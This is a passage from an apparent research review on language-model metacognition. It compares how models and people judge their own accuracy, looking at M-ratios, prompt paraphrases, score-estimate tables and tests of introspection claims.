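Suppose a model's first answers are right on 80 questions out of 100, and it notices 10 of its 20 mistakes. If it must give its first answer and then rate its confidence, it can mark those 10 answers as doubtful and will show good sensitivity. If it can reason first, it may correct them and get 90 right. The remaining 10 errors are the ones it didn't notice, so its ratings may now look useless, although it monitored itself equally well in both cases. In signal detection terms, correcting the errors raises d′ and leaves less for meta-d′ to measure.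 This makes the M-ratios in the study by Servajean and Servajean hard to compare between GPT-5, which reasoned before it replied, and DeepSeek, which did not.

Yax and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using factual questions and having the models answer without written reasoning. Using separate conversations for the answer and the self-report, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, also helps, because a model can't simply defend what it has just written. But a reasoning model could solve the problem again in the second conversation, and its report would then reflect whether it can answer the question rather than whether its earlier answer was right.

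### Instructions that mean the same thing

A person who understands the instruction "answer only if you are more than 80% sure" will usually understand a paraphrase of it. Kumaran and colleagues could not assume this of Gemma 3 27B, which followed their threshold instruction only after they paraphrased it. At a threshold of 100%, where the model should never answer, only 13 of the 20 paraphrases made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions, although all 20 had the same meaning.

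An experimenter who tried only the first prompt might have concluded that Gemma can't act on its confidence. Choosing the wording that works best is like training an animal until it uses the key. This can reveal an ability, but not how cautious the model is, because the choice of prompt largely determines that. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites related findings that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's ability, and that prompting a model is not equivalent to measuring its probabilities directly. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing many wordings and reporting the spread of results.

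### People and models on the same tasks

Cash and colleagues had people and chatbots predict American football results and Oscar winners, guess what sketches depicted, and answer two sets of two-choice questions. In the last three tasks, participants estimated their total score after a practice round and again after finishing. People earned a cent for each correct answer and up to ten cents for an accurate estimate, an incentive that has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot. Each cell in the table gives the average number correct, followed by the estimates before and after the task.

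| Subject | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University questions (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4; 13.1; 12.9 | 11.5; 11.2; 9.7 | 15.5; 18.0; 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5; 13.2; 16.1 | 13.8; 17.1; 17.2 | 16.3; 22.7; 22.9 |
| Gemini | 0.9; 10.0; 14.4 | 9.8; 14.8; 16.5 | 16.7; 17.8; 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2; 14.1; 15.1 | 19.3; 18.9; 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2; 14.8; 13.7 | 14.1; 18.0; 17.5 |

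Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. ChatGPT also became more overconfident after the sketches, but its estimates hardly changed on the other tasks. Haiku was the only model whose estimates got closer to its actual score both times. Cash and colleagues conclude that people gain insight from doing a task and that chatbots mostly do not.

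The human half of that conclusion is less secure than it looks. People lowered their average estimate after all three tasks. This made the estimate more accurate when they had started too high, but less accurate on the trivia questions, where it fell below the 11 that guessing would earn. Finishing a hard quiz may simply discourage people. To show that people had insight into their performance, researchers would have to find that those who did worst lowered their estimates the most.

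Steyvers and Peters object to the comparisons of sensitivity because the study used the type 2 AUROC without controlling for accuracy. On the trivia questions, Sonnet scored 0.65 in the pooled data and people scored 0.50, but Sonnet also got 73% of the questions right and people only 52%. If all the questions were equally hard, an ideal observer with Sonnet's accuracy would score about 0.70 and one with people's accuracy about 0.52, so the difference in accuracy would by itself produce most of the gap. The fairest comparison is on the sketches, where people and ChatGPT were equally accurate. People scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76 in the pooled data, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.83 and 0.77 when averaged over individuals.

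The study's newest data are from March 2025, so they can't be used to compare current models with people. The study does show that a chatbot may match people at sorting its answers while being much worse at estimating its total score.

People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B depended less on difficulty than people's confidence does. Confidence that barely changes with difficulty will be too high on hard questions, so this doesn't make the models better judges of themselves.

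*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that confidence rose with accuracy for both the models and the human experts. The experts rated their own confidence, but the researchers computed each model's confidence from how much more probability it assigned to one of two abstracts than to the other. They call both groups "calibrated" because confidence rose with accuracy, which is a weaker property than confidence matching accuracy.

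Steyvers and Peters also note that feedback can make people better calibrated, but there is no evidence that it improves their sensitivity. Fine-tuning can improve both in a language model. A psychologist can therefore treat a person's sensitivity as fairly stable, but a result for a model may hold only until the developer trains it again.

### What would success show?

On an instrumental view, a model's confidence only has to predict which of its answers are right. If the model predicts this well by noticing which questions look hard, its users still benefit. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* accepts this for practical purposes but denies that this way of predicting shows self-knowledge.

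Even the instrumental view needs a baseline for judging a model's claims to know an answer. In the same paper, these claims matched whether the model got the answer right 84.7% of the time for GPT-5.2, 90.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 81.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were so accurate that always claiming to know would have scored higher, at 85.2%, 92.7% and 93.2% respectively. The claims still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with a type 2 d′ between 0.68 and 0.95. The mechanism also matters to users, because confidence that follows consistency will mislead them on questions where the model is consistently wrong.

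Researchers who apply different standards can seem to disagree about the facts. Liu and colleagues cite the work of Cash and colleagues as evidence that models are still far from giving effective confidence judgments, while Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots are about as accurate as people in judging their confidence. Both descriptions are defensible, since neither people nor chatbots did well on most of the tasks.

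Others require more than prediction. Steyvers and Peters regard explicit reports as the true test of a model's confidence, because token probabilities only let an outside observer infer its uncertainty. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input, and it must come from a representation about the first-order state, such as "I was guessing". They describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its internal activity passes some limit. This program meets only the first condition, because it detects tampering reliably without representing anything about itself.

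They then tested whether earlier studies meet these conditions. In the neurofeedback experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama models learned to predict labels derived from their own activity. Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before deriving the direction in the activity, which broke the direction's link with the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. For directions taken from the principal components, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

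In one experiment, Claude models detected when researchers had added a concept to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues ran a version on four open models and included trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering on those trials too, which suggests that they can detect something unusual but cannot identify its source.

The critique of the evidence is convincing, but the second condition is very demanding, and it is unclear whether people always meet it. Steyvers and Peters say that many researchers trace human confidence to a second-order representation, but they also cite work that disagrees. Singh and colleagues note that some philosophers think people know their own minds by inference, much as they know other people's, which is an easier standard to meet. Singh and colleagues apply the strict standard only to the claim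 that a model has a dedicated ability to inspect its own states. That seems right, since a company that wants to know which answers to check doesn't need a model that meets the strict standard.

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey used bets to measure awareness, and they inferred a lack of awareness from bad bets. Crediting a machine with awareness would mean inferring awareness from good bets, which doesn't follow even if everyone who knows that they are right bets high.

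Seth's objection that bets measure judgments about decisions, not conscious experience, is also stronger for machines. Nobody doubts that a blindsight patient has experiences, and the bet is supposed to show whether the patient experienced a particular stimulus, but it is disputed whether a language model has any experiences at all. By 2010, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans had built networks that bet on their own decisions, and anyone who treats good betting as sufficient for awareness would have to say that those networks were aware.
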